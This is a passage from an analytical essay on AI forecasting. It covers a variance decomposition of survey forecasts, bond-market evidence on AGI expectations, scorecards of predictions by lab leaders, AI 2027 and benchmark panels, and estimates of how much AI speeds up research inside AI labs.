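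4. They split the variance using a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within a scenario + variance of the scenarios' averages

The variance within scenarios is about 2.12 and the variance between them is 0.11, which is 94.9 and 5.1 per cent of the total. Knowing for certain which scenario will happen would therefore remove very little of an economist's uncertainty about growth.

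But this doesn't yet answer Cunningham, because most of that 94.9 per cent reflects each economist's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between economists. An economist who says that growth under rapid progress could be anything from 1 to 6 per cent adds to the variance even if all her colleagues say the same. A further split of the variance separates the two.

| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement among economists |
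|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The right-hand column is the one that bears on Cunningham's claim. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounts for 16.1 per cent of the total variance, and disagreement about the likelihood of each scenario accounts for 0.3 per cent. Pooling economists and AI experts gives almost the same figures, 15.5 and 0.4 per cent.

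The second number is tiny because economists expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. An economist at the upper quartile gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and one at the lower quartile 6.7 per cent, which moves their growth forecasts apart by about 0.13 points. The quartiles of their best guesses for growth *within* the rapid scenario, 2.9 and 4.5 per cent, are 1.6 points apart.

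The result would reverse in a group that expected AI to transform the economy. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects growth of 8 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent otherwise. The other gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects growth of 6 per cent or 2.4 per cent. For this pair, 89 per cent of the variance lies between scenarios, and most of the disagreement is about AI. If everyone expected 30 per cent growth under rapid progress, the 13-point difference between the economists' quartiles would separate their growth forecasts by more than three and a half percentage points.

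So Cunningham may be right about the argument among people who already accept that AGI would bring explosive growth, which is the argument people near the labs tend to have. But few people in the wider group surveyed accept that. An insider who tries to persuade economists by showing them a better model is therefore arguing a point on which they already mostly agree with him.

The decomposition has several weaknesses, and most of them bias it towards the conclusion that the dispute is about economics. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two is likelier as disagreement within a scenario. The quartiles of economists' probabilities for the slow scenario were 17 and 60 per cent. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart, so that difference in probability would separate two economists' growth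 forecasts by only about a quarter of a point.

Two people can also read "rapid" differently, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. One might imagine AI that only just meets the description, while the other imagines AI that far exceeds it. If they then forecast different growth rates, the method would misclassify their disagreement about AI as one about economics.

This problem is probably worse for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the next twenty years open. An economist and an engineer could agree on rapid progress by 2030 and on all the economics, and still forecast different growth for 2050 because the engineer expects AI to keep improving and the economist expects it to level off. I would therefore put much less weight on the 2050 results, where AI experts and economists differ most, than on those for 2030.

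### How much the survey says about a bubble

The simplest bubble theory is that people who work on AI have talked one another into expecting it far sooner than informed outsiders do. At face value, the results count against this theory, but the sample is a weak test of it.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3 per cent) completed the survey. The rate was probably lower among AI company staff, who were sent about 2,200 invitations, including duplicates. Thirty of them completed the survey, and 27 of those met the criteria. Around four-fifths of the invitations came from a list of heavily funded AI companies, and the study also counted people who build tools on other firms' models, so some of the 27 may never have seen an unreleased frontier model.

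The time required could also have kept out the people with the shortest timelines. An AI researcher who believes the next two years will decide the future of the world has more pressing work than a questionnaire that takes a working day and pays $800. Economists who study growth had more reason to take part. The survey team reweighted the economists' responses to correct for years of experience and continent of work, but the AI sample was too small for that.

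The published figures combine company staff, the group that matters most here, with policy researchers, but they still limit what the staff could have forecast. Three-quarters of the 52 AI experts gave rapid progress a chance of 20 per cent or less, so at most 13 gave it more. Even if all 13 worked at AI companies, the other 14 company employees, a slim majority, must have said 20 per cent or less. The AI experts' agreement with economists therefore can't be entirely due to cautious policy researchers. In their written reasons, company staff and superforecasters also mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists or policy researchers did.

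Lab leaders sound quite different from this sample. Karger and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's suggestion in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. The median AI expert forecast 4.8 per cent for 2030 and put only a 10 per cent chance on a figure above 8.3 per cent. Even assuming rapid progress, the median forecast was 7 per cent. Amodei was warning of a possibility, so the comparison isn't exact, but the low end of his range is about as high as most AI experts' worst cases. Journalists quote chief executives far more often than engineers, so part of what looks like a bubble from outside may be the opinions of a few widely quoted people.

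AI experts also disagreed among themselves more than economists did. If AI progress is rapid, the middle half of their best guesses for growth in 2045–2049 ran from 3.1 to 10 per cent, compared with 3.0 to 4.5 per cent for economists. A quarter of the AI experts therefore expected growth of at least 10 per cent, which would double the economy about every seven years. People in a bubble repeat a shared view, so their forecasts should fall in a narrow range. By that standard the economists look more like a bubble. But a narrow range can also come from shared knowledge of economic history, and the AI experts' range may be wide partly because the group mixes two professions.

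LEAP suggests that technical training may divide people on the economic question more than employment at a lab does, if its results hold up. Its computer scientists gave rapid progress a median chance of only 15 per cent, lower than its AI experts or economists did. Yet they expected the largest effects if it happened. In that case, their median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 5 per cent, compared with 4 for AI experts and 3 for economists, and they expected labour force participation to fall to 50 per cent by 2050. Computer scientists may be right that economists fail to imagine what such a system could do, or economists may be right that computer scientists underrate how much has to happen between a working system and a larger economy. Social contact with lab staff would not explain either pattern very well.

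### What bond prices could reveal

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if their forecasts are wrong, so long-term interest rates offer a different kind of evidence about what people outside the labs expect.

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Suppose a saver gives up one unit of spending now and gets back e^r units in a year, where r is the interest rate after inflation. Economists usually assume that an extra unit is worth c^(−θ) to someone who already spends c. The number θ sets how quickly extra spending loses its value: when θ is 1, a person who spends twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. Let ρ stand for impatience, and suppose that spending grows at rate g. The saver is indifferent between spending and saving when

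c^(−θ) = e^(r − ρ) × (c × e^g)^(−θ)

Dividing both sides by c^(−θ) and taking logarithms gives

r = ρ + θg

With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, growth of 2 per cent a year implies a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent implies one of 31 per cent. Nobody would lend at 3 per cent if they were sure their income would grow tenfold in a decade.

Few investors would be sure, so a calculation that allows for doubt is more useful. In this one, spending per person grows by 2 per cent a year for five years, then either continues at that rate or jumps to 30 per cent a year for the next five. The table shows the real interest rate the same model implies on a ten-year bond.

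| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17% |

A 10 per cent chance of short timelines and explosive growth would raise the interest rate by less than a tenth as much as certainty would. A bond's payout is worth more to investors if growth stays slow, because they will be poorer, so that outcome has more weight in the bond's price. Bond prices could therefore show whether investors as a whole had accepted both short timelines and explosive growth, but could hardly distinguish investors who give that combination a 10 per cent chance from those who have never thought about it. Nor could they distinguish economists from the survey's AI experts, because the two groups' unconditional growth forecasts for mid-century differ by half a percentage point.

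Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the economic survey, had used this reasoning with Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. They added that people who expected AI to kill everyone would also see little point in saving, so interest rates should rise in that case too. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so the three concluded that markets expected neither outcome in the next few decades.

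Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examined changes in American bond yields, rather than their levels, around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. In the model above, that would mean the releases made investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes less likely. If investors had been coming to accept the San Francisco consensus, yields would have risen. But the two years had a limited number of major releases, other news moved bond yields in the same weeks, and both studies predate the models that changed people's minds in 2026.

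Higher interest rates today wouldn't prove that investors had come to expect rapid growth from AI. Rates also rise when governments borrow more or companies borrow to build data centres, even if the companies' lenders expect only a decent return. Low rates are ambiguous too, since a worker who fears that AI will take her job may save more, which pushes rates down. And if most of the gains from AI go to a few shareholders, ordinary savers have no reason to expect to be rich, so they have no reason to save less.

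The most serious objection is that bond investors may not know what insiders know. An insider who thinks so can in principle profit by borrowing at a low fixed rate for thirty years and investing the money in AI companies, and some probably do. But the trade pays off only if other investors change their minds before she has to close it, and one person's savings are too small to move the market for government debt. If the people with the best information about AI have little capital and large investors get that information late, long-term interest rates could stay low until the growth insiders expect had already begun.

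## Whose forecasts have come true so far

Most of the forecasts in the previous section run to 2030 or beyond, so it is too early to score them. But insiders and outsiders have both made predictions whose deadlines have passed. If insiders see new abilities early and underrate the obstacles to using them, their predictions should have been more accurate than outsiders' about what AI can do, but less accurate about how fast people put it to work.

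### What lab leaders said in 2025

People arguing about lab leaders' accuracy often cite two statements from early 2025. In January, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, might start work that year (quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI, superintelligence*, 2025). In March, Dario Amodei said in a talk that AI would soon write nearly all code (transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The table lists these alongside less famous predictions by the two men and their companies.

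| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", with a material effect on what companies produce | End of 2025 | Mostly missed outside programming | Adoption and economy |
| Altman, January 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open | Capability |
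| Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months" until "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for software in general | Adoption |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months "AI is writing essentially all of the code" (he said "may") | March 2026 | Missed | Adoption |
| Amodei, March 2025 | On models that could help a novice make weapons: "We may actually hit that this year" | End of 2025 | Came true, by Anthropic's own judgement | Capability |
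| Amodei, March 2025 | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in two to four years | March 2029 | Open | Capability |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within five years | May 2030 | Open | Economy |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern (a goal, not a forecast) | September 2026 | Reached, according to OpenAI | Capability |

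Amodei did not say whose code he meant. He was wrong by a wide margin if he meant all the code in the world, and closer but still too early if he meant Anthropic's. The company says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, eight months after the deadline for 90 per cent. He also said, correctly so far, that a programmer would still have to specify the app, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. This makes the 90 per cent figure much less dramatic, because writing code is only part of the work.

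Amodei's forecast about weapons is much less well known. Anthropic ranks its models by danger. A model at the third level could let an unskilled person do things with chemical, biological or radiological weapons that would otherwise take, for example, a doctorate in virology. Anthropic began treating its newest model as being at that level in May 2025, two months after the talk. This is some evidence for the value of inside knowledge, although Amodei was forecasting his own company's decision.

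Altman's prediction is hard to score because "may" and "first" weaken it so much. One useful agent at one firm would satisfy the first half. The second half, about the output of companies, is a stronger claim, and the computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that it failed. OpenAI's product chief had said that ChatGPT would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms in 2025. In one case Newport describes, the resulting product spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. He makes an exception for programming, where agents had become very good. Not every insider shared Altman's hopes. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained of "overpredictions going on in the industry" and thought agents would need a decade.

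Whether a forecast has come true can depend heavily on who judges it, as OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern shows. In September 2026 the company announced that it had met the goal, which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction. Its own figures, described earlier, put the agents' success rate at 35 per cent on tasks that take a person four to eight hours. That rate would disappoint most supervisors of a human intern, but a system that costs little and can try again immediately might still be useful.

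Of the open predictions, only Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level models came with a probability. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident and allowed that people might spend the next ten years laughing at him, so a miss in 2029 would not by itself show that he was overconfident. He allowed five years for his unemployment warning, so low unemployment in 2026 is only weak evidence against it. Because he gave that warning no probability, even low unemployment in 2030 would leave room to argue that the risk had been real.

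### How AI 2027 has fared

The most thorough scoring of an insider forecast comes from the forecasters themselves. In *AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, AI takes over programming at the leading company by early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario also included numerical predictions for earlier dates, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared 15 of them with what had happened.

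The group expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's originally published curve, which contained an error.

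The group's overall figure was about 65 per cent, but this depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the group first averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84. The group's method made its own scenario look worse, so the group probably didn't choose it to favour itself.

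It then stretched the scenario's timeline to match this pace. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21 divided by 0.65 is about 32 months, which moves that date to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Because the group also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, its adjusted dates are mid-2028 for full automation of coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence. Using a single pace is crude, since a shortfall in OpenAI's valuation probably affects when coding is automated much less than a shortfall in the models' abilities would.

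In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario at 70 to 90 per cent of its planned pace and used 75 per cent as a working figure. At that pace, by mid-2027 the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The rise from 65 to 75 per cent doesn't show that progress sped up by that much, because the group also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. These included a bad miss on SWE-bench, and dropping it would raise the average even if progress had not sped up. The group also dropped predictions about computing power, which may have lowered the average.

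Self-grading is least reliable for what the group calls uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. Nobody can measure uplift directly, so the same people who made the prediction also estimate the outcome. After a METR trial found that early-2025 tools had slowed experienced programmers down, the group lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping when it wrote the scenario. Its estimate for late 2025 was then roughly the same as its original estimate for early 2025. One of the graders wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that uplift scored only 17 per cent mostly because of this revision, not because uplift had grown slowly. The AI Futures Project commented that the grade is therefore arguably too harsh.

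METR's later work inside Anthropic is closer to an outside check. *AI 2027* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would make the leading company's software research 1.9 times as fast. METR's estimates for October 2026, described earlier, imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, because METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past, when it already used some AI. METR's range was also wide. Still, the prediction that scored worst in February looks much better against METR's estimates.

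The scenario's verbal predictions are harder to grade. *AI 2027* said that the agents of mid-2025 would be "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable", which describes that year better than Altman did. The group admits that other passages were already true when it published them. A reader objected that the graders put the leading company's advantage at no more than two months without saying which company was leading. Another, commenting on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, noted that nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. By mid-2026 the clearest misses were social and political. A survey showed that public concern had not risen as predicted, and China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

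Progress slower than the *AI 2027* scenario is also weaker evidence that its authors were wrong than it seems, because the scenario was not their median forecast. The model behind it gave December 2028 for a superhuman programmer, but Eli Lifland's own median at the time was 2030 because he had added time for mistakes he couldn't foresee. By July 2025, the team's medians ran from about 2028 to 2033, according to a team member's reply to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*. The team moved its dates later during 2025, which people sealed in a bubble would be unlikely to do, and slightly earlier in mid-2026.

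### Outsiders and the benchmarks

Outsiders' forecasts of test scores have a worse record. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four tests, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each question. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) compares their forecasts with the results as of June 2022. On MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected it to rise to 12.7 per cent, but it rose to 50.3. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57.1 per cent and the result was about 68. On both tests, they gave a very low probability to scores that high.

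The forecasters did overestimate how quickly models would improve at recognising images altered to fool them. Their forecast for MATH would also have looked far better if the record result had come out a day later, because it was published on the day of the deadline, but bad luck doesn't explain their error on MMLU.

Specialists would probably have done no better that year. Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50 per cent on MATH by 2025, and someone told his group the test was pointless because it was far beyond what AI could do. He also paid Samotsvety, the successful forecasting group, for a separate forecast. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

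A year later, the specialists looked better. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked the public forecasting site Metaculus and himself highest, followed by AI experts from a large tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. He suspected that the experts had improved because they were now writing down numbers for a small reward rather than chatting in a hallway, and that experts who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right. The ranking is provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024, so he could compare its answers only with Metaculus's forecasts, not with actual results.

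Some of the superforecasters' error came from missing a piece of news. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that the MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 per cent. According to Steinhardt, they had overlooked Minerva, a model released around that time, which had already raised the record to 50 per cent. Nguyen calls this kind of omission an epistemic bubble, and in this case it affected the outsiders. A commenter under the post wrote that he had taken part in both contests but skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public. If other people with such knowledge also stayed out, the contests understate how much insiders know.

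The tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

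| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes are treated as separate tests, multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four resulted from the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, and if they count as a single surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1. That is a reason to give the experts more weight on the next AI benchmark, but not to ignore the superforecasters.

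Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The organisers attribute this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen. They also found no relation between people's accuracy so far and the level of risk they predicted, so this record can't settle who is right about extinction.

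Newer panels have kept underestimating AI's scores on tests. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the LEAP panel, which also supplied the second economic survey in the previous section, predicted the best score AI would reach on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, apparently matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

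A reader's comment there makes the jump look smaller. The test had 15 problems, so 33 per cent means five correct answers and 14 per cent means about two. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the problems AI models had solved. The experts were still wrong, because the question was about the best score, whatever the sample size. LEAP's experts include people from the industry, so this is not purely an outsiders' mistake.

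### People with short timelines forecast 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey that tested people who resemble insiders on both AI capability and its effects. At the turn of 2025, 421 people predicted that year's progress. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and posts on X, and about three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

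| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
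| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

"Later" refers to OpenAI's o3 model, whose scores arrived while the survey was open. The benchmark forecasts were far more accurate than Hypermind's from 2022, though they had several more years of trends to extend. The SWE-bench forecasts were too high, as was the one in *AI 2027*. Epoch doubted that faulty problems explained this, because it estimated the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent. In February 2026, however, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59 per cent of them, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model could therefore hardly have reached 88 per cent without passing some tests that reject correct answers.

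The revenue forecast is the most surprising result, because people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated its sales by almost half. Their starting figure was partly out of date, but Epoch calculates that even with the right one, $6.4 billion, their usual assumption of two- or threefold growth would have given at most about $19 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. The same forecasters overestimated public concern, which some of them had expected to jump as jobs disappeared.

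The forecasters also gave a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' dangers in cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A standard score for such forecasts is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Their score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time.

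In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate over a single year.

### Do the two groups make different mistakes?

The part of the hypothesis about benchmarks holds up fairly well. Outsiders underestimated test scores in 2022, in the tournament and again in late 2025. People closer to AI were usually more accurate, and their errors went in both directions. Some of those who guessed too low were very close to the field. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence scores their own predictions, reports that their January forecast of the METR time horizon already looked too low by early March.

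Ajeya Cotra, one of the people respondents named most often in the 2022 survey on deference, made a larger mistake in the same direction. Her 2020 forecast of human-level AI assumed that research would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, which a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, puts the true rate at 200 per cent. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about an old image-recognition task, on which researchers had less room to improve. Readers who adopted her dates also adopted this assumption, so in this case deference probably made people's timelines too long.

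Insiders' forecasts about adoption have a mixed record. They expected changes in work too early, predicting that agents would join companies in 2025 and that AI would write 90 per cent of code within six months. Their sales forecasts were often too low. The exception is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay sketched AI revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* found revenue well behind that sketch in mid-2026, but treated his prediction of AGI by 2027 as still open. A company can quickly buy a subscription without changing how anyone works, so forecasters can underestimate sales while overestimating how soon work will change.

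Hardly any of the outsiders' dated forecasts about adoption have come due, so it is unknown whether they would have predicted it better. Newport judged agents after the year was over, and the economists in the previous section made forecasts for 2030 and later. The tournament's climate questions offer some evidence from another field. Its experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. On these questions, people who knew a technology well were more optimistic about its spread than generalists, and more wrong, but two questions are weak evidence.

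Very small companies may offer a cleaner comparison. In an interview with Altman, the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that two or three people with AI would be running billion-dollar companies within about two and a half years. Altman replied, "I think the AI can do it sooner than that." LEAP asked experts about a higher bar, three companies worth at least $10 billion each with no more than five full-time employees. The median expert gave this a 5 per cent chance by the end of 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2032.

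### The forecasts people remember

Insiders' older failed forecasts make them look less reliable than their full record does. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020, but none were carrying passengers at the end of that year. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1985. The record on driverless cars is more mixed. They now work in some cities, but Newport describes Waymo's expansion as slow and costly because the company maps each city by hand.

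For *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and predictions whose dates had not yet passed resembled those that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust dates based on expert intuition. It applies less directly to forecasts that extend measured trends, which few of the 95 did. Today's insiders also mostly name dates much less than 15 years away.

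People tend to remember bold forecasts, which fail more often. They quote Amodei's forecast about code far more than his forecast about weapons. Sceptics benefit from the same habit, since nobody keeps a list of the people who called the MATH benchmark pointless. In his March talk, Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues had predicted in 2019 that models would earn billions of dollars within five years. That would have been an excellent forecast, but his recollection is weaker evidence than a dated record.

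The annual State of AI Report keeps a complete record of its forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. That is a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if the partial ones count half. However, the report grades its own predictions, and without a probability for each one, readers can't tell whether 48 per cent is good, since a forecaster could score much higher by making only safe predictions.

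There are fewer independent cases than forecasts. Half of the questions in Steinhardt's contest and two of the four AI questions in the tournament were about the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, so the outsiders' two best-known failures are partly the same failure. Similarly, three of the lab leaders' predictions about work came from two men within ten weeks, and both were looking at the same early coding agents.

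## Whether gains inside AI labs carry over to other work

Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code was badly wrong for software in general but only somewhat early for his own company, as one would expect if he had generalised from what he saw there. Other workplaces may resemble his company in a few years, or his company may just be unusual.

Several conditions make AI more useful inside AI labs than in most other workplaces. Much of what lab staff produce is code, and a computer can often check within minutes whether code works. The staff know the models' strengths and weaknesses better than almost anyone, and they can use the models as much as they like. Unlike a surgeon, a programmer can usually undo a mistake the same day. No law requires a licensed professional to approve a training script.

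### What the labs count

Anthropic's figure of more than 80 per cent for May 2026 is the share of code lines added to its production systems that it could trace to Claude. Its leaders have said 90 per cent or more, but they included scripts and experiments. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because it misses some of Claude's lines and because other software generated some of the remaining lines. Outsiders have doubted the higher figure. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from about October 2025, argued that Amodei's forecast had not yet come true even at Anthropic.

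Other companies have reported much smaller shares of AI-written code. In January 2026, when Anthropic gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, Fortune (2026) compared this with about 30 per cent at Microsoft and a similar figure at Salesforce. A study in *Science* estimated the share at 29 per cent for American Python code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. But Microsoft's figure was already nine months old, and the *Science* study counted functions instead of merged lines, so the gap may have been smaller.

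None of these shares measures speed. An engineer who spends an hour explaining a change to Claude and another hour checking it may have saved no time, even if Claude wrote every line.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at level 4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

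Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. The company acknowledges the risk of letting AI evaluate work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The cut-off between levels could also exaggerate the change. If a quarter of the work was just below level 4 in February, a small improvement in the models would have been enough to move all of it to level 4. The 26 per cent doesn't contradict Naam's calculation that OpenAI's agents are dependable only on research tasks of about 16 minutes, because a supervisor can catch failures.

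### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In April, the system card published with its Mythos Preview model put AI's effect on the company's overall progress "well short of" a sustained doubling.

Both statements can be true, as a calculation by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, shows. He supposes that researchers spent half their time on coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, the output of a researcher who produces M times as much code then rises by a factor of

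M^0.5 = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to researchers' output to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, the lab's progress speeds up by a factor of

2.83^0.55 = 1.77

This is close to the factor of 1.8 implied by METR's later visit to Anthropic, though METR's range was wide and the match could be a coincidence.

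A factor of 1.77 is not really "well short" of 2, so one of Kwa's inputs may be too high. The most likely one is the amount of code, because AI tends to write more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. With that figure, the same formulas give 2.1 times the output per researcher and 1.5 times the progress.

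Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to build diagrams and web interfaces that they would never have made by hand. But Anthropic says Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and that the engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have done that work without AI, so it's hard to say how many hours Claude saved. Kwa's central estimate is that researchers' output rose about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree.

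### Feeling faster

Staff estimate larger gains than these. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers can badly misjudge their own speed.

METR's evidence came from a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

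The slowdown is now out of date, because the developers used models from early 2025. Kwa also attributes part of their misjudgement to inexperience with AI. Even then, other trials had found gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three experiments with 4,867 developers and found that an early coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26 per cent, with a standard error of 10 points. The misjudgement is still relevant, because better models don't necessarily make people better at noticing how long they spent correcting the output.

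METR later found some evidence that newer tools sped developers up but considered it unreliable, according to Quartz (2026). Kwa explains that developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could no longer run a proper randomised trial.

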